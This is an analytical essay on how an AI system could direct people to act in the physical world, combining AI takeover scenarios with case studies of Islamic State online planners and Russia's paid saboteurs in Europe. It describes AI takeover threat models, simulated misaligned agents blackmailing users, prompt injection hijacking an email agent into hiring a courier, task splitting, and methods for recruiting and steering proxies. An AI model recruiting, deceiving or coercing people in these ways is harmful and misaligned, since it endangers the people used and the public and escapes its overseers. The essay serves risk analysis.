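# How AI systems could use people to act in the physical world: threat models and evidence

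## Why an AI system would need people to act for it

AI systems such as chatbots are computer programs that run on servers. They take in and produce text, images and sound. An AI agent, a model that can take steps on its own with tools such as a browser, an account or a wallet, can also book a flight or send an e-mail. But to move a package or open a locked door, either kind of system needs a machine it can control or a person who will do the job.

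A human proxy is a person who carries out a physical act on the instructions of someone or something that is not present. The handler is whoever finds, instructs, checks and rewards the proxy from a distance. Handlers so far have mostly been human, but writers on AI risk have argued for more than a decade, usually in reply to an objection, that an AI system could be a handler too.

According to *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay on how AI might disempower humanity, newcomers to the debate tend to focus on computers' lack of arms and legs. This does limit what software can do, though it can still do physical damage through machines it can already reach. The computer worm Stuxnet, for example, allegedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. But breaking centrifuges is a long way from steering the Iranian nuclear programme by remote control, as a commenter pointed out under *Request for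 concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a 2014 appeal for scenarios by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI risk organisation. For nearly everything else, digital intelligence acts on the world "only through human hands", as Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson put it when launching an organisation for robot safety.

The old reply is that an AI system can pay, blackmail or fool people into acting for it. *Memetic Judo #2* credits Karl von Wendt with a short version: if a mind without a body couldn't change the world much, neither could a human dictator. This works against the crude form of the objection, since dictators do very little with their own hands. But a dictator already has an army and a police force that obey, so the comparison leaves out the hard part, which is how an AI system would get anyone to obey in the first place.

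### What the takeover arguments ask of people

The best-known scenario comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the MIRI appeal quotes it in full. In it, an AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs. It emails the matching DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes DNA to order, and finds at least one person online who will receive the vials and mix them. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better machines, and after that it no longer needs human help.

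The scenario requires only one person to run one errand in an afternoon, and that person needs no skill, loyalty or understanding. Nearly all the difficulty is in the nanotechnology, which critics have focused on. *one does not simply replace the humans* calls the nanofactory step a bit of a "magic leap" and adds that an AI would go on depending on the people who maintain its servers and the power grid. On this view, an AI that needs physical agents would do best to cooperate with humans, who will trade their services for money or ideology. A commenter replied that a hostile AI would also cooperate, but only for as long as it had to. That seems right, but the AI would still depend on people, and if the nanotechnology fails, it has to manage many of them for years.

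*Stuxnet, not Skynet* also doubts the protein story, arguing that fairly ordinary advances in drones, cyberweapons, bioweapons and robots would be dangerous enough. So the case for a human helper doesn't depend on the nanotechnology, and getting a stranger to run an errand is the most ordinary step in Yudkowsky's scenario.

MIRI had asked for scenarios that relied less on future technology, and the replies already contained the main disagreement about human helpers. One commenter imagined an AI behind thousands of invented personas, funding people who believed they had found a generous investor. Another doubted that an AI would have much freedom even if it ran a company, arguing that it could negotiate a merger but couldn't hire scientists and tell them to mass-produce nerve gas. The disagreement matters because people who understand a monstrous order can refuse it or report it, so the AI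 would have to find the few who would do neither, or keep the others from understanding what they were helping to do.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* gives people a larger role. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, assumes that AI systems are coordinating against humanity and asks whether they could win. The AIs he considers can do what a capable person could do working remotely from a computer, and they need not be superintelligent. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

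Humans can switch off the servers this population runs on, so Karnofsky's scenario gives the AIs human allies who rent servers and buy property for them. The authorities would find it hard to notice anything wrong because the property officially belongs to a human. The AIs win these allies through manipulation, deception and threats, or through sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. Some allies know what they are part of, but others don't, such as people who help manufacture robots without knowing about the back doors in them. A front man for a server farm has to stay reliable for as long as the servers run, unlike Yudkowsky's helper, who runs one errand.

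To explain how AIs could be dangerous without bodies, Karnofsky asks us to imagine a vast and growing number of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilization using only the Internet. He argues that we should worry about them, and therefore about disembodied AIs too. Much of the comparison's force comes from the number of humans involved, so it applies less to a single AI agent with a modest budget.

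*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the most guarded treatment. It lists human labour as one of eleven factors that could decide whether an AI system seeking power gets it, along with others such as hacking, money and secrecy. An AI could control that labour through payment (including payment to people willing to break the law), promises, persuasion or coercion. Carlsmith attaches conditions that the bolder scenarios leave out. An AI needs people less if factories, vehicles and laboratories already run without them, because automated infrastructure would be easier for it to control. Power-seeking also gets harder once humans have detected it, and every helper is one more person who might detect it.

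Carlsmith offers the list partly to show that the step from seeking power to having it is "non-trivial". He put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and raised that to more than 10% in May 2022. Both figures are for a six-step argument as a whole, and he gives no separate estimate for the human helpers.

No one else in this literature establishes how reliably an AI could get people to act for it. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio thinks that an AI with no robotic body could wreak havoc by manipulating human minds, but he doesn't say how reliably that would work either. The scenarios show that an AI could use people in principle, but they don't show how many of the people it approached would agree, or how many of those would do the job properly.

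### Witting and unwitting proxies

A witting proxy knows the harmful purpose of the task, while an unwitting proxy does not. Not knowing the purpose is easy to confuse with not knowing who is asking. In *AGI Ruin*, a later essay quoted in *one does not simply replace the humans*, Yudkowsky's helper "has no idea they're dealing with an AGI" (an artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with human-level abilities in every area). Whether that person is an unwitting proxy depends on what they think the vials are for. Someone who sets fire to a warehouse for a stranger online is a witting proxy even if the stranger turns out to be a program.

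In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that when an AI agent hires a "tasker" through an online labour platform, the tasker's criminal liability probably depends on what the tasker knew. He compares the agent to the mastermind of a heist film, who may be the only character to know the whole plan. Task splitting means dividing a harmful plan into parts that each look harmless to the person doing them. It can make unwitting proxies of people who would refuse to help with the whole plan. Knowledge comes in degrees, though, and a courier may suspect something but decide not to ask.

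### Where the harmful instructions come from

When an AI system passes harmful instructions to a proxy, Krook writes that the harmful aim could come from three sources, which are the system's misalignment, an outsider's interference, and the user's own intent.

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools that developers build for agents, notes that in simulations, misaligned agents have blackmailed their own users. Blackmail is also one of the three means in Yudkowsky's scenario. Krook describes a more mundane possibility, in which a user sets a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime while pursuing it.

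A hijacked model is one whose behaviour an outsider has taken over. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an agent that sorts its user's e-mail could read a message with hidden text telling it to hire a courier for a delivery, and do so with the user's money. The courier would have no way to tell that the user hadn't asked for this.

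A model can also do harm by obeying a malicious user. For example, a user might ask an agent to find someone to break a rival's shop window, and the agent might comply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats what such a user can achieve as a function of the user's unaided capability, the AI's capability, and the outside access available to them. The formula is schematic and doesn't assume that the AI always helps. Showing that the AI helped requires comparing the result with what the user could have done alone.

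*JANUS* (2026), a paper on foreseeing the risks of AI agents, sorts them in much the same way, by whether unsafe behaviour starts with the user, the environment or the agent. Its agent category is wider than misalignment as defined here because it includes unsafe actions that result from vague or imperfect instructions. Such a mistake could still send someone into danger, but a model with no hidden aim has no reason to conceal it.

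A plan can have more than one origin. For example, a malicious user might start a plan that a misaligned agent then carries further than the user wanted. The remedies still differ by origin, since a model trained to refuse criminal requests might still follow instructions hidden in an e-mail. The messages could look identical to the proxy in every case.

### Five stages

Whatever the origin of the instructions, a handler who wants a physical act done has to get through five stages:

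1. Find a person. The handler needs someone in the right place who is able to do the task and willing to answer a stranger.
2. Secure cooperation. Money, shared belief, threats and false stories can all do this, and they produce different proxies. Someone who acts on a false story may stop on learning the truth.
3. Give the task. The proxy has to understand the instructions well enough to follow them, and an unwitting proxy must not understand too much.
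4. Check the result. The handler isn't there, and often has only the proxy's word for what happened. Krook points out that a hired human also lends an AI agent the five senses, but the agent still has to trust the report.
5. Reward or drop the person. A handler who pays may get a second task out of the same proxy. One who doesn't may leave behind an angry witness.

Yudkowsky's scenario ends at the third stage, since the mixture is meant to show whether the helper followed instructions. Karnofsky's allies would have to go through the later stages repeatedly. A plan can fail at any stage, although a handler with plenty of candidates can start over with someone else.

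Security researchers have long assumed that recruiting human accomplices is slow and difficult, which limits how many physical attacks anyone can organise. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes this as a core assumption of their threat models. The assumption looks weaker now that AI agents can hire people through the marketplace RentAHuman, at least for errands that seem lawful.

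### Human handlers as evidence

There are few cases in which an AI system has directed a person to do physical harm, but terrorist groups, intelligence services and criminal gangs have often done so online. Their handlers face much the same limits as an AI without a body would. They can send messages, offer money and make threats, but they can't be physically present with the person they direct. In effect, they are a small-scale, real example of Karnofsky's people on another planet. They also provide a baseline for claims about AI assistance, because we can't tell what an AI system adds without knowing what handlers achieve on their own.

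An AI system is only partly like a human handler. A human handler may be backed by a state or a gang, and may have contacts near the target and a reputation that makes threats believable. An AI system may have none of these, but it could have other advantages, such as the ability to hold many conversations at once.

A bigger weakness is that the known cases are mostly those where police caught somebody or the attack succeeded in plain view. For example, a handler might write to a hundred people. Five agree, two go through with it, and police arrest one of the two. The court file then records one recruit approached and one attack carried out. It omits the ninety-five who never agreed and the three who backed out, so the handler looks far more persuasive than he was.

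Other gaps bias the record in the opposite direction. A successful operation goes unrecorded if investigators attribute a fire to an accident, or if an unwitting proxy never learns what a parcel was for. Nobody knows how large the gaps in either direction are, so they can't be corrected for.

Careless operations are probably also more likely to end in arrests, so the telltale signs in court files may be specific to bad handlers. Carlsmith similarly argues that weaker AI systems are more likely to misbehave where humans will catch and correct them, and that more capable ones should give fewer visible warnings even if nobody has fixed the underlying problem. A shortage of known AI handlers would therefore offer little reassurance.

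One documented case proves that a handler can get a stranger through a given stage by messages alone, but it gives almost no information about how often that works. Measuring that requires a completion rate, which is the share of assigned tasks or known plots that proxies carry out as intended. Even a careful list of known plots leaves out the ones that nobody noticed.

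## Islamic State planners who directed attacks online

The Islamic State (also called ISIL or ISIS), a jihadist group that seized large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014, left an unusually detailed record of handlers directing violence over the Internet. A virtual planner is a member of a terrorist group who guides an attacker in another country through online messages. According to *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning* (Dass, 2024), this guidance could include a choice of target, a method of attack, and ideological or logistical support. Some planners provided all of these, while others did little more than encourage a recruit.

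According to *ISIL's Virtual Planners* (Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, 2017), the planners belonged to the group's division for attacks abroad. Each covered a region that suited his nationality and languages. Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker, worked with Britons and Americans, and Rachid Kassim, who was French, worked with other French people.

### From public posts to private messages

Contact usually began on Twitter, where planners posted publicly under known names and sympathisers could find them. The planner then moved the conversation to an encrypted messaging app, where he answered the recruit's questions, encouraged him and steered him towards a target. Before the attack, the planner asked the recruit for a video or written statement of allegiance to the Islamic State, which let the group claim responsibility for violence by someone none of its members had ever met.

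Many recruits had first asked for help getting to Syria. By late 2015 that journey had become difficult, and planners increasingly told people to attack at home instead. *Not 'lone wolves' after all*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, found the same sequence in several countries.

The recruits did much of the work of making contact. Mohammed Yazdani, an engineer in the Indian city of Hyderabad, found his handler by searching Twitter for the group's name. He already wanted to join, and he took the handler's authority for granted. The planners didn't need to talk neutral strangers into murder or hide the purpose of the task. All the recruits described below were witting proxies.

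Even among sympathisers, most contacts probably led nowhere. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman report that Indian intelligence officials believed one planner was in touch with more than 800 Indians, far more than were ever found in Indian plots. Some people refused outright, including Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton, a Minnesota man whom Hussain and another British planner asked in 2014 to carry out an attack in the United States. We know about this only because a court later convicted him of lying about the contact.

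### Junaid Hussain and Munir Abdulkader

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sentencing Memorandum of United States* (2016) describes one of Hussain's plots almost day by day. Munir Abdulkader, a student from Ohio, began posting support for the Islamic State on Twitter in 2014, which brought him to the FBI's attention. An FBI source got to know him in January 2015, months before the plot began.

At that point Abdulkader wanted to fight in Syria. He obtained a passport and saved money for the trip, but by late April a series of arrests had made him nervous about travelling. Hussain told him the journey was too risky and that he should consider an attack inside the United States, preferably on military personnel.

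On 7 May Abdulkader and the source discussed possible targets and the training they would need. They met again on 11 May, and Abdulkader exchanged messages with Hussain during the meeting. Military bases looked too well guarded, and Abdulkader kept suggesting a police station. Hussain combined the ideas into a plan in which Abdulkader and the source would murder a soldier at home, film it and send Hussain the recording, then attack the police station and fight until officers killed them.

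Abdulkader also insisted that the victim be someone who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan. Later that day, Hussain sent him personal information and pictures of a particular man, and on 14 May he sent the man's home address.

Over the following week Abdulkader went with the source to look at the police station, and then to a shooting range, while FBI agents watched. He reported to Hussain after each trip, and Hussain encouraged him. On 21 May he bought a rifle in a sale arranged through the source, and the FBI arrested him immediately.

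It is unclear how much of this was Hussain's doing. Prosecutors wrote the memorandum to request a 25-year prison sentence, so they had good reason to stress that Abdulkader was under a terrorist's direction. The Associated Press reported in *Ex-chemistry student gets 20 years in plot to behead US vet* that Abdulkader's lawyer blamed both Hussain and the FBI informant at the sentencing, where the judge gave Abdulkader 20 years.

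The messages suggest that Hussain and Abdulkader both shaped the plot. Working entirely online, Hussain persuaded Abdulkader not to go to Syria, picked the victim and worked out the order of events. Attacking the police station was largely Abdulkader's idea. The source gave Abdulkader company and access to a gun, and nobody can say whether he would have got as far with only Hussain to talk to.

Hussain clearly couldn't check who else was involved. Abdulkader reported to him honestly but didn't know that his accomplice worked for the FBI, so Hussain didn't learn it either.

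### Al-Sudani's two American recruits

Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, a Sudanese planner in Syria who also called himself Abu Issa al-Amriki, worked much faster. His dealings with Emanuel Lutchman lasted from 25 to 30 December 2015, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) covers all of them.

Lutchman was 25 and lived in Rochester, New York. He had a history of mental illness, had spent much of the previous decade in prison, and had no job. He found al-Sudani's contact details in an Islamic State document and wrote to him on Christmas Day to ask what life was like in the group's territory. Al-Sudani replied that the Syrian border was closed, and that a newcomer with nobody to vouch for him would have to prove himself. Lutchman said he had been thinking about organising an attack. Al-Sudani told him to do it on New Year's Eve, and promised to vouch for him afterwards so he could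 join the group in Libya.

Al-Sudani was supposedly directing an attack, but he gave Lutchman few specific instructions. When Lutchman asked him for the best target, he said only to look for the biggest crowds. The next day he asked Lutchman not to share any details, in case the authorities were reading their messages, and Lutchman chose a restaurant by himself. Al-Sudani's only repeated request was for the videos of allegiance.

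Lutchman thought he had three accomplices, but all three were cooperating with the FBI. One went shopping with him for weapons and supplies and paid the bill, about $40. On 29 December Lutchman began to suspect another and told al-Sudani, who advised him to be careful but not to stop anyone's jihad. So Lutchman carried on with the other two. He recorded his video the next day, and agents arrested him as soon as he finished. He too was sentenced to 20 years, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *New York Man Sentenced to 20 Years*.

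Mohamed Jalloh, a former member of the Virginia Army National Guard, tried twice in 2015 to reach Islamic State territory in Libya. He also sent money to al-Sudani, whereas Russia's paid saboteurs in Europe expect their handlers to pay them. In March 2016 al-Sudani introduced him to a contact in the United States so that the two could plan an attack together, but the contact was an FBI source. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Jalloh met the source twice and said he constantly thought about carrying out an attack.

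An airstrike killed al-Sudani on 22 April 2016, but Jalloh still bought a rifle in early July. The FBI arrested him the next day. A plot could evidently continue after its planner died, although the FBI's source was still involved and may have helped to keep this one going.

Jalloh received an 11-year sentence and left prison in 2024. On 12 March 2026 he walked into a military training class at Old Dominion University in Virginia, where he had once studied and had re-enrolled, and opened fire. He killed the instructor, Lieutenant Colonel Brandon Shah, and wounded two students before cadets overpowered and killed him. Old Dominion University's *Post-Action Review* (2026), which an outside law firm carried out, describes the shooting as a targeted terror attack by a single individual. Al-Sudani had been dead for almost ten years, and Jalloh's motivation seems to have existed before al-Sudani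 became involved and to have lasted long after, so it's hard to attribute much of it to him.

### What the counts measure

Dass cites two counts of how often Islamic State plots involved a planner and adds his own count of how such plots turned out.

| Plots counted | Period | Test for online involvement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State-inspired plots targeting the United States | March 2014 to March 2017 | Some online communication with a planner | 8 of 38 |
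| Islamic State-associated plots in Europe | January 2014 to October 2016 | Some online instruction from the group's networks | At least 16 of 38 |
| Islamic State plots directed online | 2014 to 2020 | All of them qualify | 89% of 57 failed |

The first two totals are both 38 by coincidence. The American test is looser, since it includes conversations in which the planner gave no instructions, yet the American share is about half the European one. Some accounts of the European data give 19 plots instead of 16 because they include three by former foreign fighters, who may have needed less help from a planner.

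Dass's 89% failure rate means about 51 failures and six successes. Security services foiled most of the failed plots before anyone carried them out. Dass suggests this was because the authorities can intercept online communications and the planners had few experienced people on the ground.

He doesn't explain how he classified attacks that were carried out but went badly. In May 2015, for example, two gunmen attacked a contest for cartoons of Muhammad in Garland, Texas. At least one of them had been in contact with Hussain. They wounded a guard before a police officer shot them dead. In Indonesia, a remotely guided bomber blew himself up in a police compound without knocking over a nearby flowerpot. One could count either as a failure or as a completed attack that did less damage than its planner wanted.

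The remaining 11% is a completion rate for known plots, so it leaves out refusals such as Ali-Skelton's. It also does not measure obedience, since Abdulkader and Lutchman did nearly everything their planners asked until the FBI stepped in. The figure depends heavily on how hard the police were looking, so using it to estimate what an AI handler could achieve assumes that the police would look about as hard.

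*"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute article, concludes that virtually planned attacks in Europe and the United States had been less successful than attacks using the group's older method of sending foreign fighters home.

### A major innovation or bad coaching?

Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman nevertheless argue that virtual planners "revolutionized" jihadist attacks abroad. Earlier propagandists, such as the al-Qaeda preacher Anwar al-Awlaki, could reach a huge audience with online sermons, but they mostly had to hope that somebody would act on them. A planner could talk to one person every day, answer his doubts and apply the kind of social pressure found within a cell. He could do this from Syria, without risking the arrest of an experienced operative. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman concede that recruits without in-person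 training often lack the skill to carry out their orders, and that intelligence agencies may intercept the messages.

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks these concessions undermine most of the case. In 2017 he argued that planners had little or no control over their recruits, who were often naive, talkative, troubled or incapable. Planners couldn't judge these traits well through messages, didn't know the area, and gave a lot of poor advice. And because a planner and a recruit without existing ties have to find each other in the open, the police can find the recruit there too. An informant then has a great advantage over the planner because he can meet the recruit in person.

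The American cases support Mueller's argument. In five of the seven he examined, an FBI informant or undercover agent had also made contact with the recruit, and no one except attackers died in any of the seven.

The French cases of 2016 are harder to reconcile with Mueller's argument. In July of that year, two men cut the throat of an 85-year-old priest in northern France. According to the Anchorage Daily News, they had not known each other until their handler introduced them and arranged for them to meet, only days before the murder. Mueller treats this killing as an exception.

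The same handler, Kassim, was behind a failed attempt in September to blow up a car near Notre-Dame Cathedral in Paris. One of the women involved, Sarah Hervouët, had been preparing a different attack in south-east France, in which the police were supposed to kill her. She had written her will and recorded her pledge, but then no longer wanted to carry it out. Kassim put her in touch with two women who were planning an attack in Paris. The bomb didn't go off, but one of the women stabbed a police officer during the arrests.

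In both cases, Kassim's main contribution was to introduce people. He knew several willing people who didn't know each other, and he could move them between plots when one of them balked. This was useful, and Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman are right to emphasize it. But he couldn't make anyone competent. The murder succeeded without technical skill, while the car bomb plot required some and failed. Introductions are also risky for the planner, as Jalloh's arrest shows, although al-Sudani died before he could learn of it.

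This fits Dass's finding that most of the few successful plots used simple methods such as knives and vehicles. So Mueller seems right that planners had little control and added little skill, but attacks that require little skill can still kill people.

Planners did sometimes try to provide more than advice. In Yazdani's case, Indian investigators believe, handlers spent 17 months guiding a cell in Hyderabad and arranged for other people to leave weapons and chemicals for it. The pistols turned out to be rusty, and the recruits couldn't follow the instructions for making explosives. The police were already listening to their phone calls and arrested them in June 2016. (The men's families deny that there was a plot and accuse the authorities of planting evidence.)

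A plot in Sydney a year later got further. Islamic State members sent parts and explosives to a group of brothers, who built a bomb that Australian police described as fully functioning, but never got it onto a plane. The brothers were put in touch with their planner by another brother, an Islamic State commander in Syria, rather than meeting him by chance online.

Local or personal ties also mattered in the Moscow attack of 22 March 2024, when four Tajik men killed more than 130 people at the Crocus City Hall concert venue. The Islamic State claimed the attack, and the evidence pointed to its affiliate in Afghanistan, known as IS-K. In an interrogation video, one attacker said an online preacher had contacted him on Telegram and offered him money. Other reports name a different contact as the main planner. Nobody has publicly established who these contacts were or how much they directed.

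If online planners did run the Moscow attack, it would be by far their deadliest success and would count heavily against Mueller's view. But Dass reports that the attackers apparently had links to a wider network in Dagestan, a region of southern Russia, where raids turned up explosives and other weapons. They may also have had links in Turkey and Tajikistan. An interrogation video is weak evidence, and it can't show what the attackers would have managed without the network. Dass concludes that virtual planning often falls short of large-scale attacks unless someone provides coordination and logistics on the ground. US intelligence had also warned Russia of a possible attack, so even this plot had not stayed entirely hidden.

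### Why the plots declined after 2016

The number of Islamic State plots directed by online planners fell sharply after 2016. Dass attributes the decline to the killing of key planners, mostly between 2015 and 2017, and to the group's loss of most of its territory in the Middle East by around 2018.

The killings fit the timing better than the loss of territory does, since the decline began before most of the territory was gone. But the two causes are hard to separate. A planner can send messages from anywhere, but recruits looked up to Hussain and al-Sudani partly because they lived in the self-declared caliphate, which became less glamorous as it shrank. Dass adds that constant military pressure may have left the group little time for plots abroad.

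Removing one planner didn't necessarily end his plots. Shortly before he died, al-Sudani handed Yazdani over to another handler, who spoke fluent Hindi and kept the Hyderabad cell going until the arrests two months later. Killing several well-known planners within two years probably did more damage because Islamic State lost each man's contacts and reputation.

Switching off an AI handler is the closest equivalent to killing a human planner in an airstrike. It could be more thorough than killing planners one at a time, if a single developer controls every copy of the model and is willing to switch them all off. If someone else can run a copy, that copy could use the saved messages to continue the conversation, and the recruit might never notice the change. The Islamic State's planners may also have run short of time for distant plots, which would be less likely to happen to an AI handler.

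Territory matters less directly for an AI system, which needs computers to run on but doesn't need to hold a city. If the system posed as a member of an admired group, it could lose recruits as the group lost prestige. A recruit who only wanted to be paid would care much less about the group's prestige.

Informants would still be a problem for an AI handler. When Lutchman began to doubt one of his accomplices, al-Sudani had only Lutchman's messages to judge by. An AI in the same position would have to judge the other two from those same messages.

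## Russia's paid saboteurs in Europe

Russian intelligence services have mostly used people who wanted money, whereas the Islamic State's planners relied on people who already admired the group. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Russian services have directed arson, vandalism, spying and bombings in European countries that support Ukraine. Disposable agents have carried out much of this activity. They are untrained people hired for a few acts of sabotage, and their arrest does the handler little harm.

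The usual explanation for Russia's use of paid saboteurs is that it ran short of intelligence officers. After the invasion of Ukraine, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working there under diplomatic cover. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) cites figures from the risk firm Dragonfly, which found that Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, also describes the use of disposable agents as an adaptation to the expulsions.

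The shortage of officers probably explains only part of the change. Hiring many outsiders lowers the officers' share even if the officers stay as busy as before, which accounts for some of the fall. The number of attacks also grew far more than replacing lost officers would require. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, counted two incidents of arson or serious sabotage in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Outsiders are cheap, and KCSI's *A new era of Russian sabotage* points out that using them also saves the time and expense of training agents. *Russian Sabotage in the Gig-Economy Era*, an article in the RUSI Journal, compares the arrangement to the gig economy, in which people do one job at a time. Russia may have started using outsiders because it lacked officers and continued because the approach worked well enough.

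### From first contact to payment

Contact often starts on the messaging app Telegram, though friends also recruit friends, and some handlers have found people in prison. Vetting can be minimal. RUSI's paper draws on a November 2025 workshop in Warsaw, and some of the participants had posed as recruits. The recruiters asked them for a copy of a passport or a few personal details, verified nothing, and let them choose from a list of tasks.

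The first task is often small. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in the Netherlands, describes recruits who began with simple jobs for very little money. They then got bigger jobs for more money, in some cases major arson or explosives attacks. The report doesn't give the number of recruits who went that far.

Starting recruits on graffiti makes sense for a handler who can't meet them in person. Graffiti costs almost nothing to commission, and the handler can use it to test whether a stranger follows instructions and reports back. It may also make the recruit willing to do more, since someone who would have refused to burn down a shop might agree to spray a wall, and might then find the next job easier to accept.

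According to RUSI, recruiters have offered a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for putting up a camera and as much as $10,000 for murder. A Canadian teenager, Laken Pavan, received about $600 for reconnaissance in Poland. One workshop participant said Ukrainians are often offered about a tenth of what recruits in Western Europe get.

Recruits usually prove they did the work by sending photographs or video, but a handler with a network can send someone else to check the result. In September 2024 Russian military intelligence, the GRU, organised two attempts to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that makes military supplies for Ukraine. The network included a Cuban man whose job was to assess the damage. Junaid Hussain, by contrast, had only Abdulkader's own account of what was happening in Ohio.

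Payment is the least reliable step. Several workshop participants told RUSI that recruits often don't receive the promised sum. A Lithuanian court convicted an 18-year-old of setting fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024. He expected €10,000 but got a used car. A handler who needs each person only once or twice has little reason to protect his reputation for paying.

Handlers can also replace a recruit who fails and tell the next one a different story. ICCT reports that after one disposable agent's attempt to set fire to a house failed, the handlers offered a reward in a white supremacist Telegram group, falsely claiming that people of colour lived there.

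### Groups rather than loners

ICCT and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a dataset of Russian operations in Europe. As of February 2026, it listed 151 incidents since February 2022 and 172 people who took part in them. About 95% of these people had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence. Payment was the most important motive and, with one exception, it mattered even to those who sympathised with the Kremlin. Forty-four had criminal records and 11 were under 18. The largest group had roots in former Soviet countries, and many of them were Ukrainian refugees.

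About half of the perpetrators didn't live in the country they attacked. They travelled there for the job, most of them for a few hundred euros, and left immediately afterwards. So a handler doesn't always need to find someone near the target, which makes the first of the five stages easier.

The dataset is deliberately cautious, covering only incidents that authorities or media have directly attributed to Russia, according to ICCT's *Julian Lanchès and Kacper Rekawek on Russia's hybrid attacks in Europe* (2026), a note on its two compilers. This excludes rumours, but probably also many real operations. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, while the dataset has 15 incidents in Germany for all four years. The compilers also identified some incidents only in retrospect, including 29 of the 41 in the February 2026 update.

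Roughly 90% of the 172 disposable agents acted with at least one other person, and often in larger groups.

This is a share of people, so large groups raise it. If five attacks had one attacker each and another five had nine each, 45 of the 50 attackers, or 90%, would have acted with others, even though half of the attacks had a lone attacker. The dataset contains large groups, such as 11 Serbs whom police arrested in September 2025 over provocations in Paris and Berlin, including pigs' heads left outside mosques. Groups may also be easier to catch, because one member's phone can lead police to the rest. The share of incidents with a lone attacker could therefore be well above 10%, but ICCT doesn't give it.

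Still, most identified saboteurs worked with others. A handler who recruits one person with suitable friends doesn't have to find or persuade the rest. He may also use a broker, who finds or instructs proxies for him. In the Lithuanian case, the broker was a Colombian living in Spain. Messages from Russia start the process, but much of the later recruiting happens among people who know each other.

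More recent figures suggest the campaign has grown. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) summarises a November 2026 paper by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank in London. The 16% rise covers the 12 months to September 2026. Arson attacks rose from seven to 14, and incidents involving explosives from four to 11. IISS still considers unskilled people recruited online to be by far the largest group involved. Some of them are unwitting proxies who don't know what is in the packages they carry.

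Dragonfly's count is much higher, at more than 800 incidents since the war began, but it includes anything "potentially linked" to Russia. Stray military drones, which require no disposable agents, account for more than a third of the 194 incidents it recorded in the first eight months of 2026.

Short-term trends in these counts can mislead. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that Seth Jones of CSIS counted only four incidents of sabotage or attempted sabotage in the first half of 2025, a steep drop. ICCT has since added eight incidents from early 2025 to its dataset. The two counts use different criteria, but at least part of the apparent drop may be due to the time it takes to investigate incidents.

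### The London warehouse fire

Late on 20 March 2024, a group of young men set fire to a warehouse in east London that handled humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. A lorry driver tried to put the fire out, and residents of nearby flats had to leave. Nobody was hurt, but the damage came to about £1.3 million. The sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) trace the attack from the handlers down to the men at the scene.

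Dylan Earl, who was 20, lived with his parents in Leicester, worked for his father and dealt cocaine. In June 2023 he joined a Telegram channel linked to the Wagner Group, a mercenary company that the Russian leadership took under its direct control that month. He was soon in touch with two accounts called Privet Bot and Lucky Strike, which offered him money for "missions". Like Yazdani in Hyderabad, he had gone looking for the people who became his handlers.

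Earl acted mainly as a broker. On the day of the fire, he offered the job to Jake Reeves, an online contact in south London who worked at Gatwick airport and used a lot of ketamine. Reeves passed it to Nii Mensah, a friend from college. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose, who lived near him, and Ugnius Asmena, who was effectively homeless. Asmena found a driver he knew through his mother. That night Rose lit the fire while Mensah livestreamed it to Earl.

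People further down the chain knew less, and the driver was five steps away from the Wagner accounts. Earl knew that the attack was for Russia's benefit, and only he knew who had commissioned it. Reeves said someone had told him the target was a "bad person". The other three knew they were burning a warehouse but learned the reason only afterwards. The jury acquitted the driver of knowing involvement, but everyone else was a witting proxy.

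The others' lawyers argued that an arson shouldn't count as terrorism for a defendant who had no terrorist purpose. The judge gave the example of a burglar hired to steal a locked case, who doesn't know or much care what it holds. If the case contains medicine for a gravely ill person, the theft is much more serious, and the burglar took that risk when he accepted the job. She found that the arson had a terrorist connection for all five men, but that connection added less to the sentences of those who hadn't known about it. This goes somewhat further than Krook's point that a tasker's liability probably depends on what the tasker knew. The men knew enough to be guilty of arson, and their handlers' purpose made the offence more serious even for those who didn't know about it.

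Twenty minutes after the fire started, Mensah told Earl that both units were alight, and he soon asked for his money. Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000, and Reeves said his own share was to be £8,000. But the handlers criticised the attack as clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000. The men who set the fire never got the money they were promised, according to a court report in The Independent.

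Privet Bot also told Earl that the next fire needed proper approval, with the time and place agreed in advance. This suggests that Earl had set the first one on his own schedule, though this is not in the remarks. If he did, the handlers had lost control of the operation's timing.

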